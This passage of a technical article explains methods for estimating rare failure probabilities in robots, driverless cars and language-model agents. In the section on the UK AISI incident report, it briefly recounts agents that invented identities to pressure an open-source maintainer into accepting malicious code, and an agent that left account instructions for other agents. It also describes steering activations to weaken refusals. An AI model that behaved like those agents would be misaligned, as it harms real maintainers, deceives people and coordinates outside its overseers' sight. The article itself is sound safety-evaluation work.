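The four-legged robot failed in an estimated 3.58 runs per 10,000 before the extra training and 1.47 afterwards, with each estimate based on about 120,000 weighted runs. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original controller in that many runs. The weighted test produced at least 681, counting only the matched runs in which the original failed and the improved controller succeeded. In another 335 matched runs, the improved controller failed and the original succeeded. An improved agent can therefore fail in runs where its predecessor succeeded, although these counts come from deliberately risky terrain and a failure in a new place isn't necessarily a new kind of failure.

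In 50 weighted trials of a physical robot arm placing a banana on a plate, the estimated failure rate was 11.2% before (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% after (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trials that would be as informative, was only 12.4. He and colleagues therefore call the estimates imprecise, and they note that the intervals leave out uncertainty about the predictor.

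Their predictor is also used during operation to choose between the specially trained controller and the original one. If it wrongly rates a condition as safe, that condition gets little extra training, is usually handled by the original controller, and seldom appears in the test.

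## Estimating rare failures of language-model agents

Researchers developed most of these methods for cars, robots and rockets, whose operating conditions can be described by numbers such as speeds, angles and wind strengths. A language-model agent works with text: it reads an instruction, writes a command, reads what the computer returns, and may continue for hundreds of steps. Its failure probability is defined the same way, but most of the extra information that makes a logarithmic number of runs possible is harder to get.

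### Why the methods don't carry over directly

Splitting usually relies on making small changes to the conditions, such as making a car slightly faster. This is harder with text, because replacing one word of an instruction may leave its meaning intact or reverse it, as when "keep" becomes "delete". Gradients have a similar problem, because they describe the effect of a tiny change, and one word can't be turned into another in tiny steps.

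The operating distribution is seldom known either. A developer may have millions of logged requests, which is enough to draw conditions at random. But computing importance weights or applying the Metropolis–Hastings rule also requires the probability of a particular request, including requests that nobody has sent yet.

A long task usually has no obvious severity score. If an agent deletes the wrong files at step 80, its first 79 steps may look like those of any successful run.

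Each run can also be expensive. The earlier calculation for a failure probability of one in a million gave a splitting budget of 275,000 runs. At a dollar a run, splitting would cost $275,000 and plain sampling would cost $100 million for the same accuracy, so a tester with $10,000 could afford neither.

### Counting is enough at 8%

Some agents fail so often in tests that testers don't need these methods. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, gave agents a cyber-security challenge 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer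 refused.

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent draws from one distribution, the relative error would be about 30% and the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%, which is precise enough for many decisions. But the runs came from very different agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine failures in 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in a combined 44.

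The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. One failure could make others more likely, so the interval understates the real uncertainty.

The 8% also comes from tests run under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

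The same test would show very little about a much safer agent, because 122 runs without a failure would exclude only failure rates above about 2.4%, by the exact form of the rule of three. Excluding rates above one in a million takes three million such runs, and someone has to check every transcript. AISI noticed the first incident because its security team saw data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. It found the others by combining automated scans of the transcripts with expert analysis.

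### Predicting one rare token

Work on much rarer outputs of language models began with a far simpler task, which Wu and Hilton (2024) call low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A model reads a short random text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then outputs the token with the highest logit. The tester picks a target token and estimates the probability that the model will output it when given a random text.

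The only obstacle left in this task is that text is discrete. Wu and Hilton built the texts by drawing each token independently from a known list, so the probability of any text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The target's logit serves as a severity score. One run is a single pass through a transformer with one, two or four layers, which is tiny by present standards.

They used eight distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, shuffled English words and fragments of Python code. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts. For each distribution, they then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method about 65,536 runs. With that budget, plain sampling nearly always produces no hits.

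Two of their methods are importance samplers. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position i, it draws token x with probability proportional to

pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where pᵢ is the original probability, sᵢ(x) is the average effect of that token on the target's logit as estimated from gradients, and T controls how strongly the sampler favours helpful tokens. This gradient sampler adds up separate effects, so it can miss a model that outputs the target only when, say, the last two tokens match.

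Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can handle such combinations. It draws whole texts with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so the method takes a random walk through texts, replacing one token at a time. It uses the gradient only to propose a replacement, then applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule with the actual logit to accept or reject it.

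### Extrapolating from activations

Both samplers have to find texts that produce the target. Wu and Hilton wanted a method that could work even when no one can find such a text. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if random.

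Their main attempt, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works with the model's activation, here the 512 numbers from which the model computes its logits. The method records one activation from each of 65,536 ordinary runs and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. It then combines the first part of every activation with the second part of every other, which gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that produce the target. Sorting lets a computer find that fraction without listing all the pairs.

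The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent; being uncorrelated is not enough. In the best case, where both parts contribute equally to the target, the method needs around 1/√p runs to get a positive estimate. That is about 1,000 runs when p is one in a million and 32,000 when p is one in a billion. This saves a great many runs, but the number needed still grows as a power of 1/p. If one part alone determines the output, recombining the parts saves no runs.

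### How to score an estimate

To compare methods on probabilities that span four powers of ten, researchers need a loss, a number that measures how bad an estimate is. Squared error won't do, because the most common tokens would dominate it. One alternative is the squared error of the logarithm,

(ln p̂ − ln p)²,

where p̂ is the estimate. Wu and Hilton mainly use Itakura–Saito loss, which is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

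Squared log error and Itakura–Saito loss both depend only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂, but Itakura–Saito loss penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten has a squared log error of 5.3 in either direction, while its Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 if it is too low and 1.4 if it is too high.

Wu and Hilton prefer Itakura–Saito loss because it is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting their expected value of p. Suppose a tester thinks p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The best report under Itakura–Saito loss is the average, 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared log error, the best report is 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower.

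Neither loss can handle an estimate of zero, which importance samplers often return when they find no hits. Wu and Hilton therefore adjust every estimate x to ax^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. They leave the token being scored out of the fit to guard against overfitting. But the fit still uses the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

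After this adjustment, importance sampling did best at every model size. On the four-layer model, the average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.48 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, 1.92 for the gradient sampler and 2.16 for recombination. Fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit gave 2.48, and always guessing the best constant, which stands in for plain sampling, gave 2.62. The gradient sampler did best on the one-layer model, perhaps because smaller models are closer to linear.

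The squared log errors are easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, they averaged 2.81 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler and 6.98 for the constant guess. Taking square roots and undoing the logarithm gives typical errors of a factor of 5 and 14, respectively. Even with help from the true answers, the best method missed the factor-of-three standard on a typical token.

### Splitting in activation space

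*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models, texts and range of probabilities. Its new estimator applies splitting to activations instead of text. Activations are continuous, so small changes to them are meaningful. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the model outputs the target when the score reaches zero.

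The Markov chains require a density for activations. The true density has no known formula, so Parulekar and Liu use a fitted prior instead. They record 65,536 activations, rescale them so that the 512 coordinates are uncorrelated, and model each coordinate as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. Splitting then keeps the top 40% of a population of 2,000 at each level and moves every copy 900 Markov chain steps. Gradients of the prior keep the copies near typical activations, while the rising levels push them towards the target.

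They also repair the scoring. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with the integral running from p to p̂. The small shift ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero. The parameter α sets the balance between the two directions of error: at 1.5 they count about equally, and above that an underestimate has the larger loss. With α = 2 and no shift, the formula is exactly Itakura–Saito loss. An optional extra weight can give the rarest tokens more influence.

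The table shows the average losses without any adjustment of the estimates.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Recombination | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| Gradient sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

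The ranking depends on the loss. Splitting is best at α = 1.5, though only narrowly on the two-layer model, and recombination is best at α = 2. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss penalizes overestimates lightly at α = 2. A tester who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination, but its overestimates could be a problem for one who has to investigate every alarm.

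Importance sampling has gone from first place in Wu and Hilton's comparison to last. The main reason is the estimates of zero, which no longer get an adjustment. At α = 2, a single zero for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has a loss of about 30 million, enough to add 118,000 to an average over 256 tokens. The size of that loss depends on ε, so the table shows that the samplers often find nothing but not how much worse they are. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved its results.)

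### The fitted prior and the computing bill

Even the methods with better scores give poor estimates. At α = 1.5, a method would have an average loss of 17.3 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. Large errors dominate the average, so many individual estimates are better than that. Across tokens, the standard deviation of the error in log₁₀ p ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 for splitting (factors of 5 to over 1,000) and from 0.6 to 1.8 for recombination, depending on the distribution and model.

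Sampling noise explains almost none of this. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates five times per token, differences between repeats accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance. The chains also appeared to mix well, since the score became nearly uncorrelated with its earlier values within about 9 to 13 steps. The most likely cause is the prior. Splitting estimates how often this fitted distribution produces the target, and the fit is least reliable far in the tails, where the rare tokens are. Some of the activations that splitting finds there may not correspond to any text.

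A small experiment on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal distribution supports this explanation. With the usual prior, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 11 with a normal prior, which has thinner tails. There were no such errors with a prior that let the coordinates take extreme values together. But on two other distributions the thickness of the tails made little difference, so a tester can't choose the right prior without some idea of the answer.

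The method also takes a lot of computation, about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for one estimate on the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu count 2.3 × 10¹³ operations for the gradient sampler's 65,536 runs, or about 350 million per run, so a splitting estimate uses as much arithmetic as 7.6 million plain runs. That many runs would produce about 76 hits for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and eight for one with a probability of 10⁻⁶, giving relative errors of 11% and 36%. By this measure, plain sampling is better unless the target is rarer than about one in a million, and the same runs would provide estimates for every target token at once.

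The difference is smaller in running time. Splitting took 408 seconds per token, while the gradient sampler took 72 seconds for its 65,536 runs. By both measures, splitting used more computation than the importance samplers, which might have returned fewer zero estimates with an equal computing budget.

### Does the error grow as p falls?

Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu measure how many runs it takes to hold the error fixed as p falls. Their closest evidence is a breakdown of the α = 1.5 loss by token rarity. For recombination, the loss rises from 14 for tokens more common than about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 139 for those between 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁹ on the one-layer model, and from 10 to 95 on the four-layer model. For splitting, the loss between the same two groups rises from 13 to 18 on the one-layer model, but falls from 89 to 18 on the two-layer model and from 31 to 19 on the four-layer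 model.

The shift in the loss limits the penalty for an underestimate, and the limit is much lower for rarer tokens. With the value of ε used here, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. Splitting's worst errors are underestimates, so they are penalized less among the rarest tokens. Its losses therefore don't show that it copes equally well with any degree of rarity. The penalty for recombination's overestimates has no such limit. The reference values are also least reliable for the rarest tokens, because 2³² runs produce only about four hits at 10⁻⁹, a relative error of 48%.

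In theory, a splitting estimate with a population of 2,000 would have a relative error of about 10% at 10⁻⁵ and 13% at 10⁻⁹ if its draws were independent. The prior's errors are so much larger that this experiment cannot test the logarithmic law.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A deployed model usually chooses its tokens at random, so the same query can produce a harmful answer only some of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful answer. This gives each query a continuous score, whereas a single answer gives only success or failure. The average elicitation probability over all queries is the failure probability p.

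Their aim is to test a few hundred queries and forecast the worst among tens of thousands. They convert each elicitation probability p_E to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p_E),

which rises with p_E. Extreme value theory, the study of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail of such a score has a simple form. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for large ψ

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

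with a negative. The score that one query in n exceeds satisfies S = 1/n, so it is

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print b with the opposite sign in this last step, which looks like a slip. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Converting back gives the forecast elicitation probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p_E by the same fraction, where p_E is the elicitation probability of the worst query. If p_E is 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, that fraction is two-thirds. The predicted probability is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

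Jones and colleagues tested this on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

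They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful text when each query is answered once. Of their measures, this is the closest to p, because it is approximately np when np is small. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. Real answers can express the same thing in many ways, so measuring their probability takes repeated sampling. In a smaller test of this kind, Jones and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of 10,000 queries, and 500 where harmful answers were too rare to measure with 100. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten, but these probabilities were large enough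 to measure with a few hundred answers. At 100 or more answers per query, a test with 1,000 queries takes at least 100,000 answers, so the saving in queries is much larger than the saving in runs.

The forecast also assumes that the ten worst queries belong to the same tail as the worst query in deployment. If one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the failure, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, and the other queries' scores may not reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would be false if an adversary adapted to the model.

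### From single answers to whole runs

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to complete answers to a fixed query. The operating distribution does not prevent this, because the randomness comes from the model, which provides the probability of every token it writes.

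They first show why one answer per query isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 such requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers common by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample from this steered model and correct for the steering with importance weights. They use the cross-entropy method to choose how strongly to steer. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and they report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

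The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. Its reference values came from 10,000 plain answers per query, which contain one harmful answer on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴, so the reference has a relative error of 100%. A fixed saving of 10 to 20 times also isn't a scaling law. If the model that judges which answers are harmful wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, no sampling method can measure a rate much below that.

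*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also works with complete texts, but uses a Markov chain that moves from one text to another. It studies a small model trained to write children's stories and treats unusually difficult prose as the unwanted behaviour. A readability formula provides the severity score, but few agent failures have such a score. The paper compares its results with 4.2 million plain samples. It also reports that the chain could almost stop moving when it reached texts that were both very difficult and unusually probable, until the researchers capped the score.

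An agent's run alternates between its own tokens and responses from its environment. The probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of those tokens and responses. If the original and steered agents face the same environment, the response probabilities are the same for both and cancel out of the importance weight. Importance sampling therefore doesn't require a model of how a website or a user will respond.

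However, the remaining weights multiply over every token. Suppose each token's log weight varies independently with a variance of 0.01 and is unrelated to whether the run fails. Uneven weights then multiply the number of runs needed by about 2.7 over 100 tokens and by roughly 500 million over 2,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by steering only the first part of an answer and leaving the rest to the original model. A tester of agents would similarly have to steer only at the few steps that decide whether a run fails, and would need to know which steps those are.

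Parulekar and Liu leave failures over whole trajectories to future work. Splitting could avoid the weights by copying unfinished runs, as in the simulation of two cars moving into the same lane. In a test like AISI's, the levels might be contacting an outside site, creating a false account and submitting malicious code. The tester could copy the agent's transcript and virtual machine, but not the live internet or the maintainer reading the agent's messages, so the test would have to simulate both.

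## What a small estimated probability shows about a real agent

Splitting, importance sampling and bridge sampling estimate how often an agent fails in a particular simulator under an assumed operating distribution. They reduce only sampling error, which comes from making a limited number of runs. If a simulated maintainer were easier to fool than a real one, the agent's failure probability in the simulator would differ from its real one, and no sampling method would reveal the difference. Sinha and colleagues take the operating distribution as known, so every failure lies inside the modelled domain by definition.

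### When the simulator and the world differ

Let p_sim be the failure probability in the simulator and p_real the one in the world. The total variation distance δ between the simulated and real distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of conditions. The conditions in which the agent fails are one such set, so if the agent behaves the same way in both places,

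|p_real − p_sim| ≤ δ.

Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs in one run in 10,000. Then δ is at least 10⁻⁴, and the real failure probability could be 10⁻⁴ even if the simulator estimate of 10⁻⁸ is exact. A tester who relies on this bound alone can claim a failure probability of around 10⁻⁸ only if the two distributions match to within about 10⁻⁸.

A limit on ratios gives a more useful bound. If no condition is more than R times likelier in the world than in the simulator, then

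p_real ≤ R × p_sim.

With R = 3, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ supports a claim of 3 × 10⁻⁸. The ratio matters only in the conditions that lead to failure, and its average over the simulated failures is exactly p_real/p_sim if the simulator can produce every real condition. A tester can therefore examine the failures that splitting found and ask how much more common each would be in the world than in the simulator.

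In the normal example, where failure is a value above 4.75, the failure probability is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed distribution. If the condition's real standard deviation is 1.05 instead of 1, the total variation distance between the real and assumed distributions is only about 2.4%, but the failure probability triples. The same 5% error multiplies a one-in-a-billion failure probability by 5.6. Two hundred observations are enough to measure a standard deviation to within about 5%, but they give almost no information about whether the distribution is still normal near 4.75.

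Some real conditions will break any limit on the ratio, because the simulator can't produce them at all. The simulator's physics may also be wrong, so that the agent succeeds in simulation and fails in the same conditions in the world. Adding both gives

p_real ≤ R × p_sim + ε + η,

where ε is the real probability of conditions that break the limit, and η is the probability that a real run fails in other conditions where the simulator would have shown a success. More simulated runs don't reduce either term.

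Dietrich and colleagues built an error of this kind into their cruise control test. They started with distances and speeds that a simplified model labels safe if the car can brake at 8 m/s². When they reduced the braking to 3 m/s², some of those conditions led to collisions.

If the tester knows the largest possible error in the simulated severity score, they can lower the failure threshold by that amount. Every real failure then also counts as a failure in simulation, so η is zero. In the normal example, lowering the threshold by 5%, from 4.75 to 4.51, raises the estimate to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

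A margin doesn't help with components that the simulation leaves out. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator in which Autoware, an open-source driving system, had an estimated crash rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The test gave Autoware's planning software the true positions of surrounding objects and states of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore excludes every crash that starts with a perception error, like the one in which sunlight blinded OpenPilot's camera.

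Sinha and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with a wrong operating distribution. One is to look for unfamiliar conditions after deployment. The other, distributional robustness, is to calculate the highest failure probability over all distributions within some distance of the assumed one. If that distance is total variation, with a limit of δ, the highest probability is p_sim + δ, so this approach helps only if the tester can justify a stricter measure of distance.

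### An assessment at one in a million

Suppose an agent must fail less than once in a million runs. The tester repeats splitting ten times, each time with a fresh population. The ten estimates average 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and have a standard deviation of 60% of that average, so the relative error of the average is about 19%. By the budget given earlier, this takes roughly 100,000 runs in total.

The tester should report an interval on a logarithmic scale. For a single repeat, an ordinary interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side would include negative probabilities. If s is the standard error of ln p, which for small errors is close to the relative error, the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by exp(1.96s) to the estimate multiplied by it. With only ten repeats, 2.26 replaces 1.96, and the interval is 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. (The tester should average the estimates before taking the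 logarithm, since averaging their logarithms gives a figure that is too low.)

The upper end of the interval has to be far enough below the requirement to allow for errors in the simulator. The last column of the table assumes R = 3 and reserves 3 × 10⁻⁷ for ε and η.

| Standard error of ln p | 95% interval: divide and multiply by | Highest passing estimate, perfect simulator | Highest passing estimate, imperfect simulator |
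|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.56 | 3 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In the example, multiplying the upper end by 3 gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁷, which leaves 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the simulator's errors. Even if the simulator's physics were perfect, the tester would have to show that ε is below 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. One way is to record real conditions and check that none breaks the limit. Because the assessment combines two uncertain statements, each needs 97.5% confidence for both to hold with 95% confidence, and the rule of three becomes 3.7/N. The tester therefore needs about 12 million recorded conditions.

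This is four times the three million failure-free real runs that would settle the question directly. It may still be easier to record conditions than to run the agent, because the agent doesn't have to be present and the same records can be reused for later versions. But the number of observations again grows as 1/p, and only an assumption about the shape of the real distribution can avoid that.

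The tester should compare two agents by the ratio of their estimated failure probabilities. The standard error of the log ratio is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two log estimates. If each log estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the log ratio has a standard error of 0.28, and the estimates must differ by a factor of at least 1.7 before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Simulator errors cancel if the agents fail in the same conditions. If one agent fails in fog and the other in glare, the simulator may make fog too common and glare too rare, or the reverse. When the real and simulated densities can differ by a factor of 3 in either direction, the real ratio can differ from the simulated one by a factor of 9. The estimates would then have to differ by a factor of about 16 (9 times 1.7) to allow for both simulator and sampling error.

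### Checking an estimator without knowing the answer

All this assumes that the estimator gives the simulator's failure probability correctly. If that probability is one in a million, checking the estimate directly takes about 100 million plain runs, so testers have to rely on indirect checks.

One is to loosen the definition of failure until plain sampling works. At a probability of one in a thousand, 100,000 plain runs give about 100 failures and a relative error of 10%. If the fast method gives a conflicting estimate there, something is wrong with it. Agreement is little evidence that the method accounts for failures that matter only at the strict threshold. In the earlier example of a car with a camera that low sun can blind, an estimator that missed every blinded-camera run would underestimate the probability of coming within one second of a collision by only 0.1%, but its estimate of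 the crash probability would be about a hundred times too low.

Repeating the whole procedure with fresh seeds reveals ordinary sampling error and, as with splitting, any region that only some repeats find. It doesn't reveal an error that every repeat shares, so each repeat must redo any training. If they all use the same failure predictor or surrogate model, the spread of their estimates won't reflect that model's error.

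The tester can also plant failures by making the agent fail under conditions with a known probability. A planted failure with probability 10⁻⁷ raises an estimate of 10⁻⁶ by only 10%, which sampling error could easily hide. It is better to check whether the planted failures appear among the sampled failures with the right total weight. A colleague should choose the conditions, so that the tester can't tune the method to find them. If the method finds 20 out of 20 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 14% of failures of that kind. Natural failures may be harder to find, for instance because the severity score doesn't predict them.

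None of these checks tests the simulator, because both the estimate and the result it is compared with come from the simulator. Testing the simulator requires real-world data.

### What driverless fleets can measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five areas of the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas. The table uses Waymo's published rates, and its approximate crash counts come from those rates and the reported reductions. Each error is one over the square root of the count.

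| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Relative error | Miles for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 7% | 150 million |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 11% | 340 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58% | 9 billion |

With only three serious crashes, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a factor of 14. Even the upper end is about 85% below the human benchmark. The fleet's record is therefore enough to show that its serious crashes are much rarer than those of human drivers, but not to estimate their rate precisely. The count could also be too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. One more serious crash would raise the estimated rate by a third.

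The fleet had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, according to an earlier edition of Waymo's data, so it was adding about 51 million a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would need about 43 more years to measure its rate of serious crashes to within 10%. It would also have passed 275 million miles in early July, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. That test also requires a count of deaths, which Waymo doesn't report separately because it considers its mileage too low to detect a difference in fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. Waymo also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, and its totals combine many software releases.

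Peer-reviewed studies support the more common rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two such studies by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark. The second covered 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

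The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which of them an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Both analyses depend on companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

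A fleet that has driven 271 million miles can measure event rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per mile to within 10%. If it had no events of some kind over that distance, it could bound their rate at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show that a rate is lower still, a developer has to rely on simulation or other evidence. Waymo points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This tests the software on situations that kill people now, but not on any new kind of crash that the software might cause.

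Fleet data can also test a simulator. If the simulator predicts the rate of minor crashes, a developer can compare that prediction with the 183 injury crashes on the road. As with milder thresholds, the weakness is that a simulator could predict minor crashes well and still leave out the conditions that cause fatal ones.

### Adding what the tester already believes

Testers usually have evidence about an agent beyond its real-world test results. They may have checked its design, verified a simple backup system that stops the car, or tested the agent in simulation. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such evidence with real-world runs without requiring a complete prior distribution for p. The tester states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable conclusion.

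Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Let b be the failure probability the tester wants to rule out exceeding, a the lower figure the engineers aimed for, and θ the tester's confidence, before the test, that they achieved it. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at a and the rest just above b. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that p is no higher than b is therefore at least

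θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Reaching 95% takes about

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − a)

runs. For b = 10⁻⁶ and a = 10⁻⁸, this gives:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver, when its designers aimed to make it a hundred times safer. The car needs 69 million miles if the prior confidence that it meets the designers' goal is 90%, and 476 million if that confidence is 10%. The classical method requires 275 million.

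A rare-event estimate could supply part of the prior confidence. If splitting gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the tester is 90% confident that the agent's real failure probability is no higher, 750,000 real-world runs without a failure would be enough to support a bound of one in a million. This is a quarter of what the rule of three requires, but prior evidence changes only the constant factor, so the number of runs still grows as 1/b.

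One objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. With 90% prior confidence, the odds that the engineers met their goal are 9 to 1 before the test, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The 750,000 runs therefore improve the odds by a factor of only 2.1. With 95% prior confidence, no runs would be needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how often similar systems with similar verification proved free of safety faults, but someone would have had to observe those systems for a very long time to know this. They reply that the method at least makes the tester state and defend the belief, whereas a standard prior can add optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified. The method also can't support a claim stronger than the engineers' goal, however many runs succeed.

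The advantage can disappear when failures occur. In one of their examples, a fleet has had 43 deaths and the aim is to show that its fatality rate is 20% below the human one. Classical testing requires 5.0 billion miles, while their method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Much of this distance comes from assuming that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The least favourable prior puts all of that 90% at the limit, where 43 deaths are almost impossible. Raising the limit to 10⁻¹² would reduce the distance to about 45 billion miles, although no test could tell the two limits apart.

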